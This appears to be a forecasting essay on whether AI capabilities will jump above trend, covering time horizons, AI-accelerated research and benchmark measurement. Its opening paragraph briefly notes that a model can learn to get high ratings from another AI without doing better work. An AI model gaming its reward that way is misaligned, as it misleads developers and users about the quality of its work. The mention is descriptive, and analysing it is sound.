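Most of these tests have answers that a program can check, so they are better evidence about transfer between subjects than about transfer to work that is hard to judge. Developers don't rely on transfer alone for that kind of work. Microsoft AI, for example, also rewards answers that another AI model rates highly, which extends RL to qualities such as helpfulness. These ratings are less reliable than checking a mathematical answer, because a model can learn to get high ratings without doing better work. Even code is only partly checkable. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many programs pass the same tests, but some are better designed.

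In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the market for environments is evidence of weak transfer. If models generalised well, he says, AI companies wouldn't need to pay for practice with web browsers and Excel one skill at a time. He accepts that teaching common tools once, during training, makes sense, but says most jobs also depend on company-specific skills that developers can't all build in beforehand. The argument fits Cheng and colleagues' results, although paying for practice doesn't prove that a model would have failed without it. An AI company may want the model to have a skill sooner or use it more reliably.

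Weak transfer makes a jump on a broad index less likely. If RL put a model a year ahead of trend on a quarter of an index's benchmarks and left the rest on trend, the index would be only about three months ahead. Claude Mythos Preview, which was much further ahead in exploit development than on the public ECI, fits this pattern.

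## Why might a large advance leave the trend unbroken?

A large advance can leave the trend unbroken because earlier large advances produced the trend. If progress needs new big ideas just to continue at its usual rate, the next one normally keeps progress on trend. It causes a jump only if it is much better than the ideas it replaces. Greenblatt made this argument in September 2025, in the Redwood Research post where he also estimated one massive breakthrough every 10 years. Progress has since been faster than he forecast, but his argument has held up better than a rival account that predicted a plateau in 2026.

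### Advances that are already in the trend

A capability chart shows only the total effect of many separate advances in data, algorithms, chips and training methods. Greenblatt argues that many of these seemed big enough to the people working on them to push progress above trend. Together they produced the straight line, and without them progress would have slowed. So a promising new idea is not by itself a reason to expect above-trend progress, though a lack of such ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

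The supply of advances has kept up partly because the effort going into AI research has grown exponentially. Developers also keep moving people and computing power to whatever works best. When a new method takes off, the effort comes from other work that was also producing gains, so only the difference between the two puts a developer ahead:

months ahead after a year = 12 × share of effort moved × (relative productivity − 1)

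Suppose a developer moves 30% of its effort to a method that is 25% more productive than the work it replaces. (These numbers are invented.) After a year, the developer would be 0.9 months ahead of trend. To get six months ahead in that year, it would need the new method to be about 2.7 times as productive as the old work, even if returns never diminished.

If we estimate the number of jumps by adding up the probabilities of candidate jumps, each probability should therefore be the chance that the candidate beats what it replaces by the whole threshold, which may be far lower than the chance that it works.

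OpenAI's recent history illustrates how one source of gains can replace another. By thezvi's account, reasoning and later training supplied almost all of its progress until late 2025, and its pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. This large improvement in pretraining appears to have moved the overall trend only a little. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference equals about two months of progress a year. The comparison is imperfect, because the two indexes may differ and the first half-year covered by OpenAI's figure came before its loss began falling quickly.

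### Would better RL environments cause a jump?

Greenblatt expected better reinforcement learning (RL) environments to mostly keep the trend going. His test case was the common argument that developers had scaled up RL compute but trained on poor environments, so capabilities would leap once they got good ones. He agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but thought they had already done so in late 2024 and 2025.

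Developers may have only just started to take environment quality seriously, in which case the earlier trend would include little of the benefit from better environments. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be taken from other work that was probably not much less useful. Better environments could still cause a jump if working on them were a far better use of resources than everything else, but he saw little public evidence for that. The formula above shows how much better it would have to be.

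Greenblatt expected progress to speed up gradually as AI systems get better at building environments, rather than take off once they can build good ones themselves. His reason was that models that can't yet build environments alone can already help people build them. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do this alone, which he expected in about three years.

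An 80% horizon of 24 hours could arrive in the spring of 2027 instead of the autumn of 2028. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching 24 hours would take another 2.6 doublings, or about 11 months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

Evidence from real work supports the gradual ramp, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The Russian report gives a success rate of only 29% for building training and evaluation environments. So people still have to do or fix much of this work, and the agents' help has grown without an obvious threshold.

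Greenblatt agreed that developers were making serious mistakes in their biggest training runs, but he expected them to keep doing so. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on a new cluster of chips, and by the time it has solved the problems it is already moving to a larger scale. If every generation of models loses about the same share of its compute to mistakes, the trend line is lower than it could be but just as steep. Fixing the mistakes would give a one-time gain, which Greenblatt doubted could exceed fourfold, or about half a year of progress, because a company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had found the problems.

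The last candidate was a hidden advance in checking answers. OpenAI was rumoured to have made it when its model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Better checking of written proofs might not help much with code, which programs can often test already. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance, so the field must have been close.

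### When does a sum of advances look smooth?

Whether the sum of many advances looks smooth depends on how many there are, how much they vary in size and whether they tend to arrive together. Suppose progress comes from n equally large advances a year, arriving independently at random times. The typical deviation from trend after a year (one standard deviation) is:

typical deviation in months = 12 / √n

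| Advances per year | Progress from each | Typical deviation after a year | Chance of being six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 1.2 months | Almost zero |
| 25 | 2 weeks | 2.4 months | 1% |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months | 21% |
| 1 | 1 year | 12 months | 26% |

If the field makes 25 advances a year, each moves it forward by two weeks. An advance of that size might make someone's career, but a six-month lead would appear only about once in a century.

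The result changes a great deal when advances differ in size. Suppose 50 small advances supply half of an average year's progress. The other half comes from large advances, each worth a full year of progress, which arrive once every two years on average. The large advances then produce half of the progress but 99% of the variation around the trend. The expected number of jumps therefore depends mainly on how often large advances happen, and hardly at all on the number of small ones.

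Progress is also less smooth when advances arrive together, which could happen if a new data centre makes many projects possible at once. If each pair of n advances has a correlation of ρ, the typical deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 100 advances and a correlation of only 0.1, it rises from 1.2 months to about 4. Shifting effort makes progress smoother, because researchers work more on one source of gains as another runs out.

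The record fits a mixture of many small advances and a few large ones. In 2025 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both came within about two weeks of the trend for reasoning models, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI fitted the slope partly to those models. The level shift that reasoning models brought in 2024 was so large that small independent advances would almost never add up to it by chance. Greenblatt's argument also implies such a mixture, because he allowed for rare breakthroughs large enough to break the trend.

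### What if the advances stop?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives a less reassuring account of the same history. It models progress with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that grow almost exponentially at first, rise fastest at a halfway mark called the inflection point, and then flatten. The curves were fitted to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

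A single S-curve put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Their main model has two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason at length. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning needs a strong base model. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

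The paper also proves a general result: when S-curves are multiplied together, each one adds a roughly constant amount to the exponential growth rate until its inflection point, and soon adds almost nothing after that. With three equally steep curves, the growth rate falls from three units to two, then to one, then to zero as each curve passes its inflection point. Growth can continue at a steady rate only if new curves keep starting.

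Ge and colleagues agree with Greenblatt that the trend depends on new advances, but they disagree about whether to expect more. Greenblatt treats a long run of advances as evidence that more will come, while accepting that they could peter out. Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees further advances, and leave the question to people who know the field. A forecaster should usually side with Greenblatt for the next year or two, because developers have found new sources of gains many times, but the case for doing so is weaker over longer periods.

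The curve-fitting adds less than it seems to. The paper scores each curve by its average squared error, and the square root gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Flexible curves (splines) for base and reasoning | 512 | 23 minutes |
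| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors all come from the same 15 models used to fit the curves, and the two-part S-curve model has more parameters than METR's exponential. The curves were also fitted differently. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, and the two-part models to predict success on individual tasks. The bottom row shows how much the choice of target matters. With γ₂ close to zero, the model in that row becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it could have scored at least as well if fitted to the same target.

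Scoring errors in minutes also gives the newest models most of the weight. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, counts about ten times as much as a 100% error for GPT-4, which has a horizon of about five minutes. METR's more basic objection to S-curves is that their early part looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings. Ge and colleagues accept most of these limits. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

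### Did growth flatten in 2026?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

To compare this with the earlier forecasts, we have to calculate some of them roughly. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The single S-curve's inflection point is around June 2025, when METR's estimates were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. The two-part model would have reached about six hours by July 2026. Reasoning could then add less than one more doubling, and base ability less than another.

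In a 2025 post, Greenblatt expected AI to handle month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, by around September 2028. Steady exponential growth from GPT-5's horizon to that level would give a horizon of 14 to 18 hours in November 2026, depending on which METR estimate for GPT-5 we use. Cotra made her own forecast in January 2026.

| Forecast | 50% horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | At most 3.3 hours |
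| Base and reasoning S-curves | Probably under 12 hours, certainly under 24 |
| Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation | 14 to 18 hours |
| Cotra's extrapolation of the trend since 2019 | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast | 24 hours |
| METR's November result | Up to 27 hours |

The single S-curve already looked doubtful before the paper came out, since METR had estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 (interval 110 to 1,268). By November 2026, the curve's ceiling was too low by a factor of eight. METR's change of tasks makes all these comparisons inexact, but the January expansion of its task set raised no model's estimate by more than 55%. The two-part model's error is smaller, and its upper limit could still be right if the new tasks had a large enough effect. But that model doesn't easily explain why horizons were still doubling every few months.

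The exact doubling time is less certain. An increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The new results therefore clearly contradict a plateau but are weaker evidence of another acceleration.

Ge and colleagues could reply that a new breakthrough arrived, as their model requires. Their paper is dated 9 February 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began its rapid fall that month. Their fit had base ability levelling off since late 2024 and could not represent a second rise. The reply is a fair defence of the mechanism, but a forecast that allows for any number of new S-curves can't predict when growth will stop. Growth has continued even though nothing since reasoning has looked like a breakthrough of that size on a capability index.

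The trend has continued mainly where programs can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in the same update. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam finds a larger gap in company data. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, agents complete real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with hours on benchmarks. Progress on the messy work that the chart hardly covers could still plateau or follow a very different trend.

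### How good were Greenblatt's own forecasts?

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt was too optimistic about scaling up reinforcement learning. His argument that most advances are already part of the trend was partly a response to that mistake. He was later too pessimistic.

In the spring of 2026 he wrote, again for Redwood Research, that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had significantly exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had done so again even after he accounted for the earlier surprises. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be a good deal faster. In the same post he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. Part of that rise comes from a slightly weaker definition of automation. On a stricter one, he put the chance at about 26%.

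Greenblatt's predictions were furthest off for large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought the factor was around 20, and possibly well over 100. Horizons are longer on these tasks because a model can write its own tests and keep improving its program until they pass, so a mistake slows the project but rarely ruins it. Once a model reliably notices and fixes its errors, each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. Greenblatt thought models had already reached this stage on such tasks, earlier than he had predicted.

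This refutes his estimate of the pace and shows that progress in one kind of work can speed up sharply. It doesn't refute the argument about advances already in the trend, because a model can exceed a forecaster's expectations without being ahead of trend. Opus 4.6 surprised both Greenblatt and Cotra, yet its public ECI score was almost two points below the line for reasoning models. Cotra decided in March that her January forecasts were much too conservative, but METR's figure of 27 hours was close to her original median of 24. After 15 months, that figure is four to six months ahead of Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation, which looks more like a somewhat steeper slope than a jump.

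His claim about RL environments has also held up so far. In the revision he became more confident in reinforcement learning, so better environments may have helped, but he didn't report a sudden improvement in them. His new optimism about pretraining is harder to reconcile with the argument. He expected a substantial increase in training compute to speed up progress in 2026, but larger training runs have been part of the trend for years. The two views are consistent only if compute was about to grow faster than usual, or if its returns were about to improve.

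The argument is weakest when the process that produces advances changes, because it depends on the supply of new ideas growing roughly as it has in the past. AI systems that do research could make that supply grow faster. Greenblatt allowed for this in 2025 but expected little effect soon. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help. The cause is still disputed. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. With either cause, many ordinary advances can make the trend much steeper without any single jump.

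## Which uncertainties change the estimate most?

The definition of a jump changes the estimate most. The base case covers three years and assumes one jump every 10 years, which is Greenblatt's central rate for massive breakthroughs from any cause. Each row of the table changes one input.

| Change from the base case | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 10 | 0.30 |
| One jump per 20 years | 3 / 20 | 0.15 |
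| One jump per 7 years | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
| Two-year period | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Five-year period | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |
| Lower threshold, with two jumps in 3.75 years | 3 × 2 / 3.75 | 1.6 |

Only the last row gives an estimate above one. It counts reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview as the two jumps between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026. Combining the highest rate and the longest period from the other rows gives only 5/7, or about 0.71.

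The expected number is 1.6 if Mythos Preview counts as a sudden gain and 0.8 if it doesn't. That difference is larger than the full ranges for the rate (0.28) and the period (0.30) combined. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index but only about one month ahead of the field on the public one. The 1.6 could be too low, because a threshold that includes Mythos Preview might also include some less famous models.

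A more recent record doesn't make the estimated rate more precise, because it also contains only two events. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% range for the lower threshold is 0.3 to 5.1 jumps in three years, compared with 0.06 to 0.96 for the base case. In both cases the top of the range is about 15 times the bottom.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are just as sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Different framings of the same definition shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years. However, people with similar training often disagreed even when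 they looked at the same data, and few past forecasts have resolved, so it is hard to tell whose judgment to trust. An agreed definition of a jump would probably remove the largest difference in the table but not produce a consensus.

### Would faster research bring more jumps?

The base rate comes from years when people did nearly all AI research themselves. If AI speeds up research, the number of jumps per calendar year may rise. For example, if the expected number of jumps is proportional to research progress, doubling the old pace would fit six years' worth of progress into three calendar years and raise the expected number from 0.30 to 0.60.

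If the faster pace becomes the new trend, however, a gain also has to be twice as large to count as a jump:

expected number = old rate × years × pace × share of gains still large enough

Nobody knows what share of sudden AI gains would be excluded by doubling the minimum size for a gain to count, because that depends on how quickly gains become rarer as they get larger. In AI Impacts' historical record, 88 discontinuities were worth at least 10 years of progress and 39 were worth at least 100. If the number falls smoothly between those sizes, doubling the minimum excludes about 22% of them. Large gains seem to be rarer in AI, so doubling the minimum might exclude many more.

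The next table applies the formula to two estimates of the pace. Google DeepMind measured a rise of about 1.3 times in its own rate of progress, but the rise was not statistically significant. METR estimated a rise of 1.9 times for Anthropic.

| Assumption | Pace 1.3 times the old one | Pace 1.9 times the old one |
|---|---|---|
| The required gain stays the same size | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| It grows with the pace, and doubling it removes 22% of gains | 0.36 | 0.45 |
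| It grows with the pace, and doubling it removes half of gains | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It grows with the pace, and doubling it removes three-quarters | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Faster research could therefore nearly double the number of jumps or nearly halve it. Either effect is smaller than that of the lower threshold.

AI help may also produce mostly small advances. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of tasks in launching one and 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models. If AI mainly speeds up routine work such as monitoring, it will add many small advances, which make progress faster and smoother. The number of jumps would rise more if AI began to supply the major ideas.

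### Is AI speeding up research at every company?

The evidence for a large speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic, where METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI help accounted for most of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure, that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

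In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast a year later. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain is impressive, but recent models are strongest on tasks like this one, which have a clear score and allow repeated attempts.

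Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. The first finding on research automation in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The second is that some parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details:

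- The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists.
- AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits.
- Agents handled 11.9% of requests to add code entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April.
- An internal index of 92 benchmarks rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

The new slope is about 30% steeper, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about six months of data, the result is compatible with both no change and a 30% speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than AI help.

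In the week Google released Argon to the public, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, went further. He told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of model development.

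Timing could explain part of the difference, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But Kavukcuoglu's explanation covered Argon too, so the two accounts conflict for that model. He also qualified his claim, saying the gains came largely from bets made six or seven months earlier, with no big sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. That puts the bets in April or May, when agents were completing fewer than a tenth of code changes on their own.

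The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figures. Neither source is neutral, since a safety report that finds little acceleration makes a release easier to justify, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking while investors worried about Google's spending. For a forecast of the whole field, a multiplier closer to 1.3 than to 1.9 seems reasonable until another company reports results like those METR found at Anthropic.

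Experts also disagree about where AI's growing role in research will lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers saw this role as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. According to the Russian article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since told the research company Gladstone AI that they expect full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, a base rate from decades of human research will be a poor guide to most of the next three years.

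### What if spending on compute stops growing?

Slower growth in compute would reduce progress but make a given gain stand out more. Rzeczpospolita's *Google ma plan obrony przed zbuntowaną AI. Sabotaż botów to realny scenariusz* describes a Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The estimate is the product of yearly growth of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, or 11.25 times in total.

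If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. Since capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow to about 62% of its old rate, or ln(4.5) / ln(11.25). If the number of jumps is proportional to progress, the expected number in the base case would fall from 0.30 to 0.19. It could fall further, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

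On the flatter trend, though, a sudden fivefold gain in effective compute would equal about 13 months of progress instead of 8, so some gains that would have missed a one-year threshold would pass it. The net effect on the number of jumps is therefore uncertain, even though total progress would clearly be lower.

Financial pressure could plausibly cause a slowdown, as could limits on chips and data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest $205 billion in AI in 2026. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* reports that the company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors objected to the plan, and that it is now using up its cash quickly.

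### Rivals and unreleased models

Overlap between developers' discoveries affects an estimate built company by company more than one based on the field's history. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of making a large discovery in the next three years. If the discoveries would all be different, and each would put its developer ahead of the field, the expected number is 0.30. If all three would make the same discovery at about the same time, it's about 0.10, because the second and third developers would only be catching up. Greenblatt's rate avoids this problem by counting breakthroughs for the field as a whole.

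Counting each company's departures from its own trend would greatly inflate the number of sudden gains. Argon, for example, was above Google's trend, but Google had fallen behind, so the model was much less of a leap for the field. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi called it a substantial advance for Google but wasn't tempted away from the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Unreleased models make the timing of jumps uncertain. In the discussion of Argon, Brin said Google would be a couple of models ahead internally by the time the video came out. Outsiders can misjudge release dates badly. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted Gemini 4 would become generally available in June 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to February 2028. Google released it on 13 October 2026, about five months before the interval began.

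Longer release delays have a modest effect on a three-year count. If developers start releasing new models six months later than they do now, the public sees two and a half years of progress during those three years. That lowers the base case from 0.30 to 0.25, and the estimate with the lower threshold from 1.6 to 1.3. The effect is larger if developers delay the most capable models longest, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

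### Can anyone tell which gains come from scaling?

Counting only jumps from scaling lowers the base case from 0.30 to between 0.05 and 0.25, depending on how a forecaster classifies AlexNet and GPT-1. That range is hard to narrow because several explanations can fit the same gain.

It is hard to tell whether Argon's above-trend score came from scaling or from research. The October report credited the score to investment and compute, which would make it a gain from scaling. Kavukcuoglu credited the Gemini 4 models largely to self-improvement, which would make the score mostly a gain from research. Both could be partly right, since a larger model may be better at helping researchers find a better algorithm. Whether that algorithm counts as a result of scaling depends on the definition.

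A third explanation, from Marcus, is that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, programs that verify answers, and the software that surrounds a model, rather than from scaling the model. These tools clearly matter. But developers also use RLVR to train models to work with them, so a gain that appears only when a model has its tools may still depend on more training. A fair test would give old and new models the same tools, then compare models that differ only in training compute.

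### How much of the record can outsiders use?

Very little public data connects training compute with capability. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from such data but audited it instead. He compiled a record of 62 selected models, 27 closed and 35 with openly available parameters, and froze it on 12 August 2026. He then checked which measurements existed for the same models, whether scores on old and new versions of a benchmark were comparable, and how many independent sources the data came from.

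| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| Training compute estimated | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon measured | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate. The seven models with both measurements also come from a narrow period and differ in data and algorithms as well as compute, so a line fitted to them can't show how much of a gain came from scaling.

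Costa also found that changing the benchmark version can stretch the scale. Across seven models measured on both METR's old and new task sets, each doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Refitting the whole trend on the new set largely cancels the stretch, because the trend gets steeper too. But comparing new scores with the old trend, which doubled every 165 days, can produce a false jump. If two models are four doublings apart on the old set and about 4.8 apart on the new one, the extra 0.8 doublings would look like a lead of about four and a half months.

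The choice of scale matters for ordinary tests too. When Costa compared six models on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 in percentages, 1.98 in logarithms and 0.98 on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The change of test looked like a simple shift in difficulty only on the log-odds scale. Six or seven models are too few to confirm this, since Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

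METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, so an error in METR's tasks could affect all 52.

The sample limits how widely these findings apply. Costa chose models for a planned comparison of compute and capability, so METR's large share partly reflects that choice. The comparison of task sets also ignores error in the old scores. The audit covers only public evidence, and companies may have much better records of their own models. Still, the audit gives good reason to doubt any public forecast that gives a precise figure for scaling's share.

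### Do benchmark jumps show up in real work?

A jump on a benchmark may be smaller, or absent, in the work people want AI to do. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), tested this with data from OpenAI and Google on how often agents inside the companies complete real tasks of different lengths. He looked for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He then compared the results with the horizons predicted from the ECI, using the rule that about five ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon.

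The predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 41 times Google's 9 minutes. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons wouldn't change the number of jumps. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter, a model six months ahead on the benchmark would also be six months ahead in real work. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more because, if true, some jumps on the benchmark would not occur in real work.

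OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest faster progress. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling task length lowered success by 10 or 11 percentage points, while success at each length rose by 22 or 23 points over the period. That improvement is equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest benchmark trend. The two findings are compatible if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones. An 80% horizon can also stay short because of a few kinds of work that agents rarely complete.

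Part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure task length. He acknowledges that benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, or from 22 months to about 7. The data also cover only two companies, with only one period for Google. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

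METR noted in January that it and most other benchmark developers mainly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. These tasks make a benchmark sensitive to new progress, but they are also the ones where rapid gains are most likely. By contrast, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Could developers see a new skill coming?

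A reliable warning during training would make sudden gains less surprising. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested a warning for induction, the skill of noticing that a sequence has appeared before and copying what came next, in very small language models. Before a model can do this, it usually forms a component that looks back at the previous piece of text. Howe used the appearance of that component as the warning.

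In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 models with the same design and settings but different random starting points. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The models developed the component in almost the same order as they acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The typical warning came 975 training steps in advance, about 15% of the way through training. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

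Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The skill emerged within the predicted interval in all 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language, with no false alarms. Changing the learning rate or batch size could more than double the number of steps between the component's appearance and the skill's, so a proportional rule worked better than a fixed gap. The skill emerged after about 1.19 times as many steps as the component. If the component appears at step 5,000, for example, the skill should appear around step 5,950.

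When Howe designed a language in which the component had another use, the simple alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn induction. Combining the alarm with early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. This is encouraging for induction, but it also shows that a developer has to understand how a skill develops before trusting a warning sign.

Frontier developers rarely have that understanding. Unlike induction, most of the skills they worry about have no known precursor. Howe could train dozens of small models and deliberately prevent some from learning, whereas a frontier developer usually has one large run and nothing to compare it with. Even if the same proportion held, a frontier developer would get about two weeks' warning of a skill that emerged at the end of a three-month run. That could help the developer prepare a safety test, but a forecaster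 would still need a base rate to estimate how many jumps to expect over three years.
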